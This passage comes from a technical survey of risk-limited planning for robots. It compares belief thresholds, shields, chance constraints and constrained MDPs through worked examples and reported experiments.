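| Before any report: cup / collision | 90% / 10% | 85% / 10% |
| Probability of the report "no cup" | 25% | 20% |
| After the report "cup": cup / collision | 96% / 4% | 85% / 10% |
| After the report "no cup": cup / collision | 72% / 28% | 85% / 10% |

The 28% comes from Bayes' rule. A collision followed by "no cup" has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and a success followed by "no cup" has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the probability of a collision given "no cup" is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28.

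A planner with a reward $R$ for the cup and a penalty $P$ for a collision always picks the left hand, because $0.9R - 0.1P$ exceeds $0.85R - 0.1P$ for any positive $R$. A planner with a limit of 0.2 on expected cost or on the probability of a collision also picks the left hand, since both hands have a risk of 0.1 and the left has the higher expected reward. Under safe reachability over beliefs, the left hand is invalid because, after the report "no cup", the belief in success is too low and the belief in a collision is too high. The right hand is valid because both of its possible beliefs meet both thresholds.

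Wang and colleagues conclude that their model better guarantees both safety and success "in all possible executions including the worst case". The guarantee covers only what the robot believes during each execution, so it does not rule out actual collisions or failures. The right hand still hits the storage in one attempt out of ten, as often as the left, and it gets the cup less often.

The right hand passes only because its sensor is useless. With the left hand's sensor, the robot's belief in success would be 68% after a report of "no cup", and the right hand would fail too. If the robot switched off the sensor after using its left hand, its belief in success would stay at 90%, and the left hand would pass. A supervisor might have to sign off every finished job with at least 80% confidence, which only the right hand allows. Even that supervisor might prefer the left hand, because three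 quarters of its jobs finish with 96% confidence and the sensor shows which jobs need checking.

### Bounded policy synthesis

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, bounded policy synthesis (BPS), searches for a policy that is valid in the belief sense. No algorithm can solve this problem in general for an unlimited number of steps, so the user sets a maximum horizon. BPS relies on an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution and produces one if it does. The search goes as follows:

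1. BPS writes down the conditions for a successful run of at most $k$ steps. The run starts from the initial belief, each belief follows from the previous one by Bayes' rule, and some belief is a goal belief while all earlier ones are safe.
2. The solver looks for a run that meets these conditions. It may choose the observations as well as the actions, so the resulting candidate plan can depend on luck.
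3. BPS works backwards through the candidate. At each step, it takes every observation that the solver did not choose, computes the belief that would follow, and calls itself to find a valid policy from there.
4. If one of these branches has no valid policy, BPS adds a condition that rules out all plans with the same beginning and the same next action. It then asks the solver for another candidate.
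5. If no candidate remains, BPS increases $k$ by one and drops the added conditions, since an action that fails with few steps left may work with more. It stops when it has a policy that covers every observation or when it reaches the maximum horizon.

BPS saves work by considering only beliefs that lie on some successful run. Wang and colleagues call this set the goal-constrained belief space. The solver also keeps what it learned from earlier queries, which made the search faster in their tests.

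Wang and colleagues tested BPS on a simulated kitchen of 24 cells with one to four obstacles in uncertain places. The robot could move in four directions, look in four directions, and pick up the cup with either hand. Moves sometimes failed, and looks sometimes gave wrong results. The maximum horizon was 20 steps. In the largest test, BPS checked about 120 plans, while they estimated that roughly $10^{21}$ or more were possible. This comparison somewhat understates the searching BPS needs, because each check calls a solver that does a great deal of searching itself.

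BPS's running time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles. The final policy is a tree with a branch for every observation, and more obstacles make the tree deeper and each belief larger. Wang also varied the maximum horizon in the kitchen with two obstacles, where the task takes at least nine steps. Below nine, the running time rose quickly with the horizon, because BPS had to rule out every plan before it could report that no valid policy existed. Beyond nine, it hardly changed. BPS may therefore also run for a long time when a designer sets thresholds that no policy can meet.

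### Failures that the robot can see

The problem with the two hands is more serious for the mining robot, because whether a gamble is valid can depend on whether the robot has a working sensor. Suppose the designer keeps the thresholds of 0.8 for success and 0.2 for harm, and the robot can see a wreck when it happens. A, which mines for type 1 at once, is invalid because one possible observation leaves the robot certain of a wreck. Even loosening the safety threshold to 0.99 would not make A valid. B is invalid for the same reason, although its failure probability is only 4%. C cannot wreck the robot, but it is also invalid, because an unlucky series of misses would use up any fixed horizon before the robot reached the goal.

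BPS starts with a horizon of one action and finds no valid policy. With two actions, the only valid policy is F, which senses and then mines in the matching mode, so BPS returns F.

Now suppose someone covers the sensor that detects wrecks, so that the robot receives the same signal after a success and after a wreck. After mining for type 1, the robot assigns 90% probability to having mined the ore and 10% to being wrecked. This belief meets both thresholds, so BPS returns A with a horizon of one action. A still destroys the robot one time in ten, because covering the sensor changes neither the ore nor the machine.

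| | Robot can see a wreck | Robot cannot see a wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a wreck after mining for type 1 | 0% or 100% | 10% |
| Is A valid? | no | yes |
| Policy that BPS returns | F | A |
| Actual probability of a wreck | 0% | 10% |

A company could meet this requirement by removing a sensor. Thresholds on states avoid this problem, because A's probability of a wreck is 10% whether or not the robot notices.

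Belief thresholds have an advantage when information arrives before the action. Suppose the kitchen robot looks into the next cell and sees an obstacle. A limit on average risk might still allow it to drive on if such sightings are rare. A belief threshold forbids this because it applies after every history of observations, so the robot has to look again or find another way round. However, belief thresholds don't distinguish between a warning like this, which should change what the robot does, and a report of damage, which comes too late to prevent it.

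### Adding a reward

Basic safe reachability also does not rank valid policies, and BPS stops at the first one it finds. With a horizon of 20 and a visible wreck, D, E and F are all valid, but their mean returns are 37, 35 and 25.

Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2019), in *Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs With Boolean and Quantitative Objectives*, maximise a reward among the policies that meet the requirement. Their method, PBPS, starts with a valid policy from BPS and looks for a better action at each belief the policy visits, counting only continuations that are valid from the belief they start in. If an action leads to a belief for which PBPS has no valid continuation, it calls BPS to search for one. Every policy PBPS produces is valid, and no round lowers the value at any belief already visited.

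For the mining robot with a visible wreck and a horizon of 20 actions, the best valid policy makes up to 18 safe attempts, then senses and mines. Its mean return is almost exactly 37.5, the same as C's. An owner who fears wrecks but accepts delay would want a policy very like this.

Wang and colleagues tested PBPS on a kitchen with 36 cells, where the robot lost 1 unit of reward for each action and 10 for entering regions it should preferably avoid. With three obstacles, PBPS achieved a reward of −16.9 in about an hour. A version that never called BPS to explore new beliefs finished in under five minutes but achieved only −31.8.

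In a second test, called Tag, the robot chases a target that it cannot see until both are in the same place. SARSOP, a standard planner that only maximises reward, achieved −6.02, but under its policy the robot's estimated probability of being able to tag the target never exceeded 53.9%. PBPS guaranteed 60% and achieved −6.87. With a threshold of 50% it achieved −6.99, which is slightly worse, even though any policy that guarantees 60% also guarantees 50%. That difference must come from approximation error or noise, so it is uncertain how much reward the guarantee sacrifices. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward PBPS can lose, but one part of that limit measures the gap to the best policy that ignores the safety requirement, and more computation does not necessarily make that part small.

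Wang and colleagues also ran PBPS ten times on a physical robot that had to fetch a can from a table without hitting a wet-floor sign or a filing cabinet. In one run the robot failed to detect the sign and ended in an unsafe state. They write that the guarantee still keeps the probability of such a state below the threshold. Ten runs are too few to confirm this, since one failure in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

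### Planning for only some observations

Much of the computation in BPS goes into preparing for every observation in advance. Wang's thesis also describes an online version, OPPS, which covers only some of the observations and replans if the robot receives one it has not covered. The user sets a limit on the probability that the robot will have to replan. Wang proves that a policy's probability of failing to complete the task is at most its probability of replanning, because at worst every attempt to replan fails.

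In the kitchen with 36 cells and four obstacles, OPPS with a replanning limit of 10% planned about five times faster than BPS. With five obstacles, OPPS took around nine minutes, while BPS did not finish within half an hour. The robot completed the task in all of these tests because it could always back out of a dead end. Wang then removed the robot's ability to move north, so it could get trapped. Even with a replanning limit of 90%, it still succeeded at least 70% of the time.

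OPPS protects safety separately from success. Before it accepts a partial policy, it checks that the belief after each observation the policy does not cover would still be safe. A robot that cannot find a new plan therefore gets stuck at a belief that meets the safety threshold. This is tolerable for a robot in an empty kitchen, but a car that stops because it has no plan may be in danger from the traffic behind it, unless the designer has included that danger among the unsafe states.

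### Shields

A shield is a filter between a planner or learning agent and the robot's motors that enforces the safety half of the requirement. Before each step, it removes the actions that could lead to harm, and the planner or agent can use the remaining actions to maximise any reward. An almost-sure shield would stop the mining robot from using either type-specific mode until it had sensed the type. A planner that maximised the mean return with the remaining actions would choose C.

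Shields help less with reaching the goal than with staying safe. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* explains that a shield can keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach the goal safely, but cannot force it to go to the goal. Under mild assumptions, the agent will get there eventually.

A shield for a fully observed model looks up the current state and returns the permitted actions, so an agent that does not know the state cannot use it directly. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) adapts such a shield by adding up, for each action, the probability that the agent's belief assigns to the states where the shield permits that action. Because the model's probabilities may be known only to within an interval, the method considers a set of possible beliefs and permits an action only if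 the total is at least a chosen level $\beta$ under every belief in the set.

For the mining robot, a shield with access to the true state would permit mining for type 1 only on type 1 ore. The belief in type 1 is 0.9, so the adapted shield permits this action at $\beta = 0.9$ and blocks it at $\beta = 0.95$. If the designer knew only that the probability of type 1 lay between 0.85 and 0.95, the shield would also block the action at $\beta = 0.9$. The test uses the belief before the action, so the result does not depend on whether the robot would be able to see the wreck. Because $\beta$ applies to each action separately, an agent that takes many permitted risks can still face a high overall probability of harm.

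Shields also need a lot of prior knowledge. He et al., who instead checked their navigation policies after training, note that such methods typically require a known model of the robot's dynamics or a handcrafted safety certificate. This is less of a problem in planning, where the model is given.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs shields for multiple agents that each see only part of a shared grid. In tests with three agents and dense obstacles, the shield sometimes had no safe joint action to propose because the agents' observations were limited. Penalising collisions did not fully replace shielding. On a three-by-three grid with two agents, an unshielded policy trained with a collision penalty still collided during training, although less often as training went on.

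## Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint sets a limit $\delta$ on the probability of a bad event over the whole execution, whereas a shield judges one action at a time. Moss and colleagues argue that users find such limits intuitive because industries such as aviation and finance already work with target failure probabilities. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a passenger in a small automated aircraft who wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford within 30 minutes and see a scenic area on the way. The passenger accepts at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. If the passenger accepted no risk at all, there would usually be no valid plan, because there is always some chance of a gust strong enough to push the aircraft off its path. A planner that ignored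 risk would choose the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the storm, where a tiny disturbance could cause a violation.

### Two problems with one name

The term "chance constraint" covers two different problems. In one, the designer marks a set $F$ of failure states and limits the probability of ever entering it. In the other, each step adds some cost, and the designer limits the probability that the total exceeds a budget $d$:

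$$\mathbb{P}(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t) \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} C(s_t,a_t) > d\Big) \le \delta$$

A failure-state limit suits collisions, while a budget limit suits wear or overloads that build up.

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* notes that a limit on the probability of reaching a failure state is a special case of an expected-cost constraint. The designer makes every failure state permanent and assigns a cost of 1 on entry and 0 otherwise. The expected cost then equals the probability of failure, as it does for the mining robot's wreck. This lets a constrained MDP bound the probability of failure, although Ono and colleagues write that constrained MDPs cannot guarantee a bound on the probability of a violation because they can limit only expected costs.

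However, the cost must not be discounted. With the mining robot's discount factor of 1/2 and a charge on the step after the wreck, policy B (one safe attempt, then mining for type 1) has an expected cost of 1%, although it wrecks the robot 4% of the time. The cost must also be charged only once per run. If the designer charges 1 for every step in an unsafe state, the expected cost is the average number of unsafe steps, which is at least the probability of failure and may be far greater. For example, a robot that scrapes along a wall for 20 steps in 1% of its runs has an expected cost of 0.2. A limit on this cost still keeps the robot safe, but it rejects many acceptable policies. If the agent can continue after a failure, the state must record whether one has already happened.

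The probability of exceeding a budget can't generally be written as the expected total of a cost that depends only on the current action. Suppose a machine works for ten steps and can run fast, which adds 1 unit of wear, or slowly, which adds none. One policy tosses a coin before every step to choose the speed. Another tosses a coin once and keeps that speed throughout. Both policies run the machine fast with probability 1/2 at every step, so any cost on running fast or slowly gives them the same expected total. But if more than 8 units of wear break the machine, the first policy breaks it about 1.1% of the time and the second breaks it half the time.

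Lu and Yi (2026) explain the difficulty in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*. Solvers for constrained MDPs rely on expected cost being a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, but the probability of exceeding a budget depends on how costs combine within one execution.

A designer could use Markov's inequality, which states that the probability of exceeding $d$ is at most the average cost divided by $d$. To guarantee a 5% limit for the machine, the average wear would then have to be at most 0.4. This excludes the policy that tosses a coin before every step, which has an average wear of 5 but easily meets the 5% limit. The designer could instead enforce the limit exactly by adding the accumulated cost to the state. Exceeding 8 units of wear then becomes an ordinary failure state, but the model becomes much larger.

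### Execution risk

To plan under a failure-state limit, the planner needs to know how much risk lies ahead from each belief. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO\**, derive this quantity, the execution risk, for POMDPs. It is the probability that the agent is in a failure state now or will enter one later if it follows the policy. Let $r(b)$ be the probability that belief $b$ assigns to failure states, and let $\tilde{b}$ be the same belief after the planner has removed those states and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Then

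$$\mathrm{er}(b) = r(b) + \big(1 - r(b)\big) \sum_{o} \eta(o \mid \tilde{b}, a)\; \mathrm{er}(\tilde{b}_{a,o})$$

where $a$ is the policy's action and $\tilde{b}_{a,o}$ is the belief that results from updating $\tilde{b}$ with the action and the observation. The agent either has failed already or has survived so far and faces the average risk of whatever comes next.

Removing the failure states stops the planner from counting one failure twice. Suppose the mining robot has mined for type 1 and cannot see whether it is wrecked. Its belief that it is wrecked is 10% on both this step and the next. If the failure states were not removed, the formula would combine these into 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, although only one wreck was possible.

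The removal also makes the algorithms considerably more complicated, as Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*. The planner calculates risk from the surviving states but reward from the full belief, so the two calculations use different probabilities for the same future observations.

### RAO*

RAO* searches forward from the current belief for the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. It relies on two optimistic estimates for beliefs it has not yet explored, one that is never below the best achievable return and one that is never above the true execution risk. It then works as follows:

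1. RAO* takes the policy that currently looks best and picks a belief that this policy can reach but that the search has not yet expanded.
2. For each action at that belief, it computes the possible next beliefs and gives each one its two estimates.
3. It gives each next belief its own risk limit, which is whatever would remain of the parent's limit if all the other next beliefs used only their estimated minimum risk. If the estimated risk of any next belief exceeds its limit, RAO* prunes the action.
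4. It works back to the starting belief, updating the estimates and choosing at each belief the action with the highest estimated return whose estimated risk fits the limit.
5. It repeats these steps until the best policy has no unexpanded beliefs left.

For the mining robot with a 5% limit, RAO* immediately prunes mining for type 1 (10% risk) and mining for type 2 (90% risk). Sensing is worth 25. For safe mining, the planner might optimistically assume that the robot will learn the ore type after a miss without sensing. The belief after a miss is then worth 50, and the estimated value of safe mining is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × ½ × 50 = 40.

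A miss has probability 0.4, and a success carries no risk, so the limit for the belief after a miss is 0.05/0.4 = 12.5%. Mining for type 1 now fits within the limit and is worth 45, compared with at most 40 for another safe attempt and 25 for sensing. RAO* has expanded only two beliefs and can stop with policy B, which earns 39 and fails 4% of the time.

B stays one percentage point below the 5% limit because no deterministic policy for this robot has a failure probability between 4% and 10%. A randomized policy could use the full 5% and earn 41.25 on average.

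B also shows that a limit does not discourage risk below it. Policy C (safe mining until it succeeds) earns 37.5 and never wrecks the robot, while B earns 1.5 more but has a 4% chance of wrecking it. An owner who thinks the gain is not worth the risk can keep the limit and also subtract a penalty for a wreck from the reward.

If RAO* stops early, it understates risk, because unexplored beliefs keep their optimistic estimates. After expanding only the first belief, it would report a risk of 0 for safe mining, although the completed policy has a risk of 4%. In a harder problem, the agent might commit to an action and only then discover that every way of continuing breaks the limit. RAMCP avoids this by starting from an upper estimate of the risk.

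Pruning alone does not establish that the remaining actions are safe, as Zhitnikov and Indelman stress. For example, an action with a risk limit of 5% might lead to two equally likely beliefs, each with an estimated minimum risk of 0. Each belief receives a limit of 10%, because the other is assumed to carry no risk. If both turn out to have a risk of 8%, neither exceeds its own limit, but the action's total risk is 8%, which exceeds its limit of 5%. RAO* therefore has to check the combined risk of every action that survives pruning.

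### Dividing the risk along a path

RAO* requires a finite set of observations, and its original version also uses discrete states. An aircraft's position varies continuously, and dividing the sky into small cells can make the running time grow exponentially. Ono and colleagues' p-Sulu planner instead assumes linear motion and normally distributed errors.

Their planner has to keep the aircraft on the right side of many boundaries at many moments, and the user's limit applies to the chance of violating any of them. This joint probability is hard to compute. Boole's inequality replaces it with a sum:

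$$\mathbb{P}(E_1 \text{ or } E_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } E_n) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{P}(E_i)$$

If the planner limits the probability of each possible violation $E_i$ to $\delta_i$, and these limits add up to at most $\delta$, then the probability of any violation along the whole path is at most $\delta$. With normally distributed errors, each $\delta_i$ becomes a safety margin, a distance that the planned path must keep from a boundary.

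The simplest way to divide the allowed probability of failure is to give every time step the same share. Suppose an aircraft has a 1% limit over 50 steps, with a standard error of one metre in its position, and passes close to a single boundary. Each step receives 0.02%, which requires a margin of 3.54 metres everywhere. But the allowance is useful only where the aircraft passes the boundary. If the planner assigns 0.9% to the closest step and divides the remaining 0.1% among the other 49, the margin at the boundary shrinks to 2.37 metres. The margin at the other steps grows to 4.1 metres, which doesn't restrict the route in open air.

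Ono and colleagues call this risk allocation, and their planner chooses the shares together with the path. Without obstacles and with a fixed schedule, this is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. If there are obstacles, the planner must also choose which side to pass them on, and if the schedule is flexible, it must choose the times. It searches over these choices and discards groups that cannot beat the best plan so far. For scheduling, *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans*, an MIT doctoral thesis, reports that reallocating risk solved an additional 10% of the benchmark scenarios compared with uniform shares.

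Even the best allocation is conservative, because Boole's inequality counts overlapping violations more than once. The overestimate is small when the risks are independent. For 20 steps at 1% each, the sum is 20% and the true probability is 18%. But if the only risk is a 1% chance that a sensor is miscalibrated, which would put the robot in violation at all 20 steps, the sum is still 20% while the true probability is 1%. A planner with a 5% limit would reject this plan even though it meets the limit. The p-Sulu planner also outputs a fixed sequence of controls, so it cannot plan to wait for an observation before deciding what to do.

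### Learning to predict failure

ConstrainedZero keeps the search through beliefs but learns its estimates from simulated experience. It extends BetaZero, a planner that uses a neural network to guide a tree search, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. The network takes the mean and standard deviation of the belief and predicts the future return, the action that a full search would choose and, in the constrained version, the probability of failure. Moss and colleagues train it by running many searches in parallel and recording for each step whether the execution failed then or later. They then retrain the network on these records and repeat the process.

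During the search, the planner combines the immediate failure probability $p$ with the predicted future probability $p'$ as $p + (1-p)p'$. This resembles the recursion for execution risk, but $p'$ comes from the ordinary belief, which still includes states that have already failed. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes failing now and failing later are independent. For a wreck that the robot cannot see, the formula would again give 19% instead of 10%.

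A fixed limit can leave the search with no permitted action, especially early in training when the predictions are poor. ConstrainedZero therefore adapts the limit at each belief. If the estimated risk of the action just tried exceeds the current threshold, the threshold rises by $\eta(1-\delta)$, where $\eta$ is here a step size. Otherwise it falls by $\eta\delta$. With a target $\delta$ of 1%, one rise is as large as 99 falls. The planner keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimated risks of the available actions, so that at least one action always qualifies. The threshold it applies can be above the target but never below it.

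Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In the first, LightDark, an agent moves along a line, sees its position clearly only near a light, and fails if it stops away from the origin. In the second, an aircraft adjusts its vertical speed to avoid another aircraft, and fails if the two pass within 50 metres vertically. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground and fails if any of it leaks. The table gives the failure rate and mean return over 100 runs.

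| Version | LightDark, limit 1% | Aircraft, limit 1% | CO₂ storage, limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| With a fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Network's action without search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |

The version with a fixed threshold did badly, although its threshold was never looser. This is probably because the selection rule gives a score of 0 to any action above the threshold. When every action is above it, they all tie and the search has no guidance.

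ConstrainedZero's measured failure rates match the targets, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a limit of 1%. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate from under 0.1% to over 5%, and zero failures are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Moss and colleagues also concede that adapting the threshold while relying on approximate predictions may cause deviations from the target.

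On LightDark, ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of return and safety than the curve of BetaZero's results for failure penalties from 10 to 1,000, and its results varied less. This supports using limits to avoid penalty tuning, but is weaker evidence that limits produce better policies. With exact solutions and an undiscounted penalty, no policy can lie above the boundary formed by the best policies for all possible penalties. ConstrainedZero's advantage must therefore come from differences in learning and search, from discounting, or from penalties that the comparison left out.

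RAlph, the planner with a learned risk predictor for fully observed problems, also gives up formal guarantees to handle larger problems. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies* reports tests with up to about 6.5 million states, whereas an earlier method with formal guarantees had reached 752. When no policy can meet the limit, the paper's objective is to find the policy with the lowest risk, with ties broken by highest return.

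### Limits on beliefs in continuous spaces

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that an ordinary chance constraint averages over future observations. Under Policy B, for example, safe mining succeeds at once in 60% of executions, which then carry no further risk. In the other 40%, the robot goes on to take a 10% risk, but the policy still meets a 5% limit because the constraint averages over both cases. Zhitnikov and Indelman acknowledge that RAO* partly addresses this by applying a limit at every belief in the search.

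Their 2023 paper proposes a constraint with two probability thresholds. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the robot must receive a sequence of observations for which every resulting belief assigns at least a stated probability to the safe states. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 applies the requirement to every sequence, much like the safe beliefs of safe reachability. The planner can then decide exactly whether an action meets the constraint while it builds the search tree, so it needs no further check after pruning. In simulations with continuous states and observations, this method was much faster than the chance-constrained baseline and led to about as many collisions. However, like other belief thresholds, the constraint lets small unnoticed risks accumulate.

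*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024; journal version 2025) extends the method to continuous actions and to searches that may stop at any time. When the planner finds that an action is unsafe, it removes the action from the tree and subtracts its contribution from the averages stored higher in the tree. Otherwise, a high return from an action the robot will never take could make an earlier action look attractive. Even with very few simulations, the chosen actions were much safer than the baseline's and had higher returns.

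The guarantee applies "with respect to the currently expanded search tree", so it does not cover observations that the planner has not sampled. In a related criticism of ConstrainedZero, Zhitnikov and Indelman say that its network learns from simulated data and that nobody knows how large its errors will be on real data.

### Certificates for a budget

Lu and Yi address budget limits in fully observed problems where the planner must estimate the transition probabilities from samples. Their method tracks the remaining budget $y$ and tabulates the probability $q_h(s,y)$ that the budget will run out when the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$. If the policy's action $a$ costs $w$ units, then

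$$q_h(s,y) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\; q_{h+1}(s',\, y - w)$$

with $q = 1$ once the budget is negative. They round the starting budget down and every cost up, so that rounding can only overstate the risk. The price is that a policy whose total cost often falls just short of the budget may fail the test.

Because the transition probabilities are estimates, the planner computes the table with the worst probabilities consistent with the data. The result is a certificate, an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds with high confidence. The planner computes the range of plausible probabilities once for each state and action. These ranges are valid for every policy it might consider, so it doesn't need new data to check each one.

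Lu and Yi prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples required is

$$|S|\,|A|\,\Big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return. The margin $\rho$ means that they compare the result with the best policy whose risk is at least $\rho$ below the limit. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The margin cannot exceed the limit itself, so for a limit of 1%, $1/\rho^2$ is at least 10,000. For the aircraft passenger's 0.001%, it is at least ten billion. Very strict limits are therefore impractical to certify from general-purpose samples alone, and designers need prior knowledge of how the system can fail.

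The result also assumes a solver that can find the best certified policy, which Lu and Yi do not claim is possible in polynomial time. They tested their algorithms on artificial problems and on controlling energy storage in a standard 14-node model of a power grid.

### Physical robots

Mestres and colleagues limit the probability of failure for robots that learn their policies in simulation. The robot must stay within a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. At each update, the algorithm computes the policy change closest to the direction of greatest improvement while keeping the estimated constraint satisfied. If the policy starts out unsafe, the updates reduce the violation.

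One theorem shows that, with high probability, any violation during training stays below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error. A designer who wants to meet the original limit exactly can tighten it by that amount. The theorem requires a lot of data. Under its formula, keeping the sampling error in the failure probability within one percentage point, with 95% confidence at each update, takes at least 88,000 simulated episodes per update.

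Mestres and colleagues then transferred the learned policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The humanoid carried out whole-body movements, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions. The team used PPO, a learning algorithm whose estimates are biased, and acknowledges that the experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theory. The demonstrations show that the method can produce working controllers, but they do not establish a failure probability on the real machines.

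### When some failures are worse than others

A limit on the probability of failure counts a scratched bumper and a fatal crash the same. It also gives the planner no reason to reduce the damage once a failure is certain. If a car can no longer avoid a collision, braking doesn't lower the probability of failure, so the planner has reason to brake only if the reward favors it.

For some systems this hardly matters. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies* considers failures that destroy the agent or otherwise end its operation, and the wreck of the mining robot is one such failure. Where failures vary in severity, the designer can set several limits. Ono and colleagues let the user attach a separate limit to each part of a plan, for instance 1% for missing the goals and 0.0001% for entering an obstacle. A designer could also allow a 1% chance of any collision but only a 0.001%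 chance of a collision above walking speed, which would give the car a reason to brake. Each extra limit adds a number to choose and a risk to estimate. Moss and colleagues leave multiple kinds of failure to future work.

Another option is to measure the harm. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest applying VaR or CVaR to the robot's distance from the safe region, which limits how deep into an obstacle it may end up. This distinguishes a graze from a direct hit, but treats hitting a wall the same as hitting a person at the same depth. To account for that difference with CVaR, a designer must put both kinds of collision on one numerical scale, whereas separate limits only require sorting the failures into classes.

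## Limits on expected cost

A limit on expected cost controls how much harm a policy does on average, which suits harm that can be measured in amounts, such as wear, delay or energy use. In a telecommunications network, transmitting at full power keeps delays short but uses the most electricity, so the operator can minimise delay subject to a limit on average power. An average is the right quantity to limit because the electricity bill depends only on total use.

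The standard model is the constrained MDP (CMDP). *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) sets out its theory, first for finite state spaces and then for infinite ones. A CMDP adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_k$ to an ordinary MDP and sets a limit $\hat{c}_i$ on the expected value of each, in its own unit. A delivery robot could have limits of 200 watt-hours, five minutes of blocking corridors and 0.001 collisions per trip. With separate limits, the designer doesn't have to decide how many minutes of blocking are as bad as a collision, which fixed penalties would require. When the agent can see the state and the model is small enough, linear programming finds the best policy exactly.

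### The linear program

The program does not search over policies directly. Its unknowns are occupation measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the whole planning problem becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \\
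\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s' \\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_i(s,a) \le \hat{c}_i \quad \text{for every cost } i \\
& x(s,a) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards $R(s,a)$ weighted by visits to $s$ with action $a$. The second line keeps the visits consistent with the model. The agent can be in $s'$ only if it started there or an earlier action led there, and arrivals from earlier actions are multiplied by $\gamma$ because they happen one step later. The third line adds up each cost in the same way as the reward and limits the total to its budget. The last line rules out negative visits.

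Every policy produces frequencies that satisfy the second and fourth lines. Conversely, taking action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$ turns any solution into a policy that depends only on the current state. Therefore, no policy that meets the cost limits does better than the one obtained from an optimal solution. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the approach to countably infinite state spaces, where the program has infinitely many unknowns, and gives two finite approximations whose values and policies converge to the optimum.

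The frequencies $x$ and the budgets must be scaled by the same factor. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* leave the frequencies unscaled, as this section does. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) multiplies them by $1-\gamma$, so that they add up to one, but leaves the budgets unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.95, a designer who copied that version would permit twenty times the intended cost.

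### A coin toss for the mining robot

The mining robot cannot see the type of ore, but it can reach only a handful of beliefs, so the program works with beliefs in place of states. Let $x_{\text{safe}}$, $x_{\text{gamble}}$ and $x_{\text{sense}}$ be the discounted number of times that the robot, not knowing the type, mines safely, mines for type 1 or senses. (Mining for type 2 earns less and fails more, so it can be left out.) After substituting for everything that follows these actions, the program is

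$$\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & 30\,x_{\text{safe}} + 45\,x_{\text{gamble}} + 25\,x_{\text{sense}} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & 0.8\,x_{\text{safe}} + x_{\text{gamble}} + x_{\text{sense}} = 1 \\
& 0.05\,x_{\text{gamble}} \le 0.025
\end{aligned}$$

with all three unknowns at least 0. A safe attempt earns 50 with probability 0.6, hence the 30. It uses up only 0.8 of the robot's opportunity, because it fails with probability 0.4 and the robot then faces the same choice again at half the value. The last line is the 5% budget. A wreck costs 1 on the step after it happens, so a 5% chance of a wreck on the first action has a discounted cost of 0.025.

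Gambling earns 45 per unit of opportunity, safe mining earns 30/0.8 = 37.5, and sensing earns 25. The best solution is to gamble as much as the budget allows and mine safely otherwise, which gives $x_{\text{gamble}} = 0.5$ and $x_{\text{safe}} = 0.625$. The expected return is 22.5 + 18.75 = 41.25.

The robot gets these frequencies by tossing a fair coin and following A (mine for type 1 at once) on heads and C (mine safely until it succeeds) on tails. The best deterministic policy within the budget is B, which gambles after one miss and earns 39.

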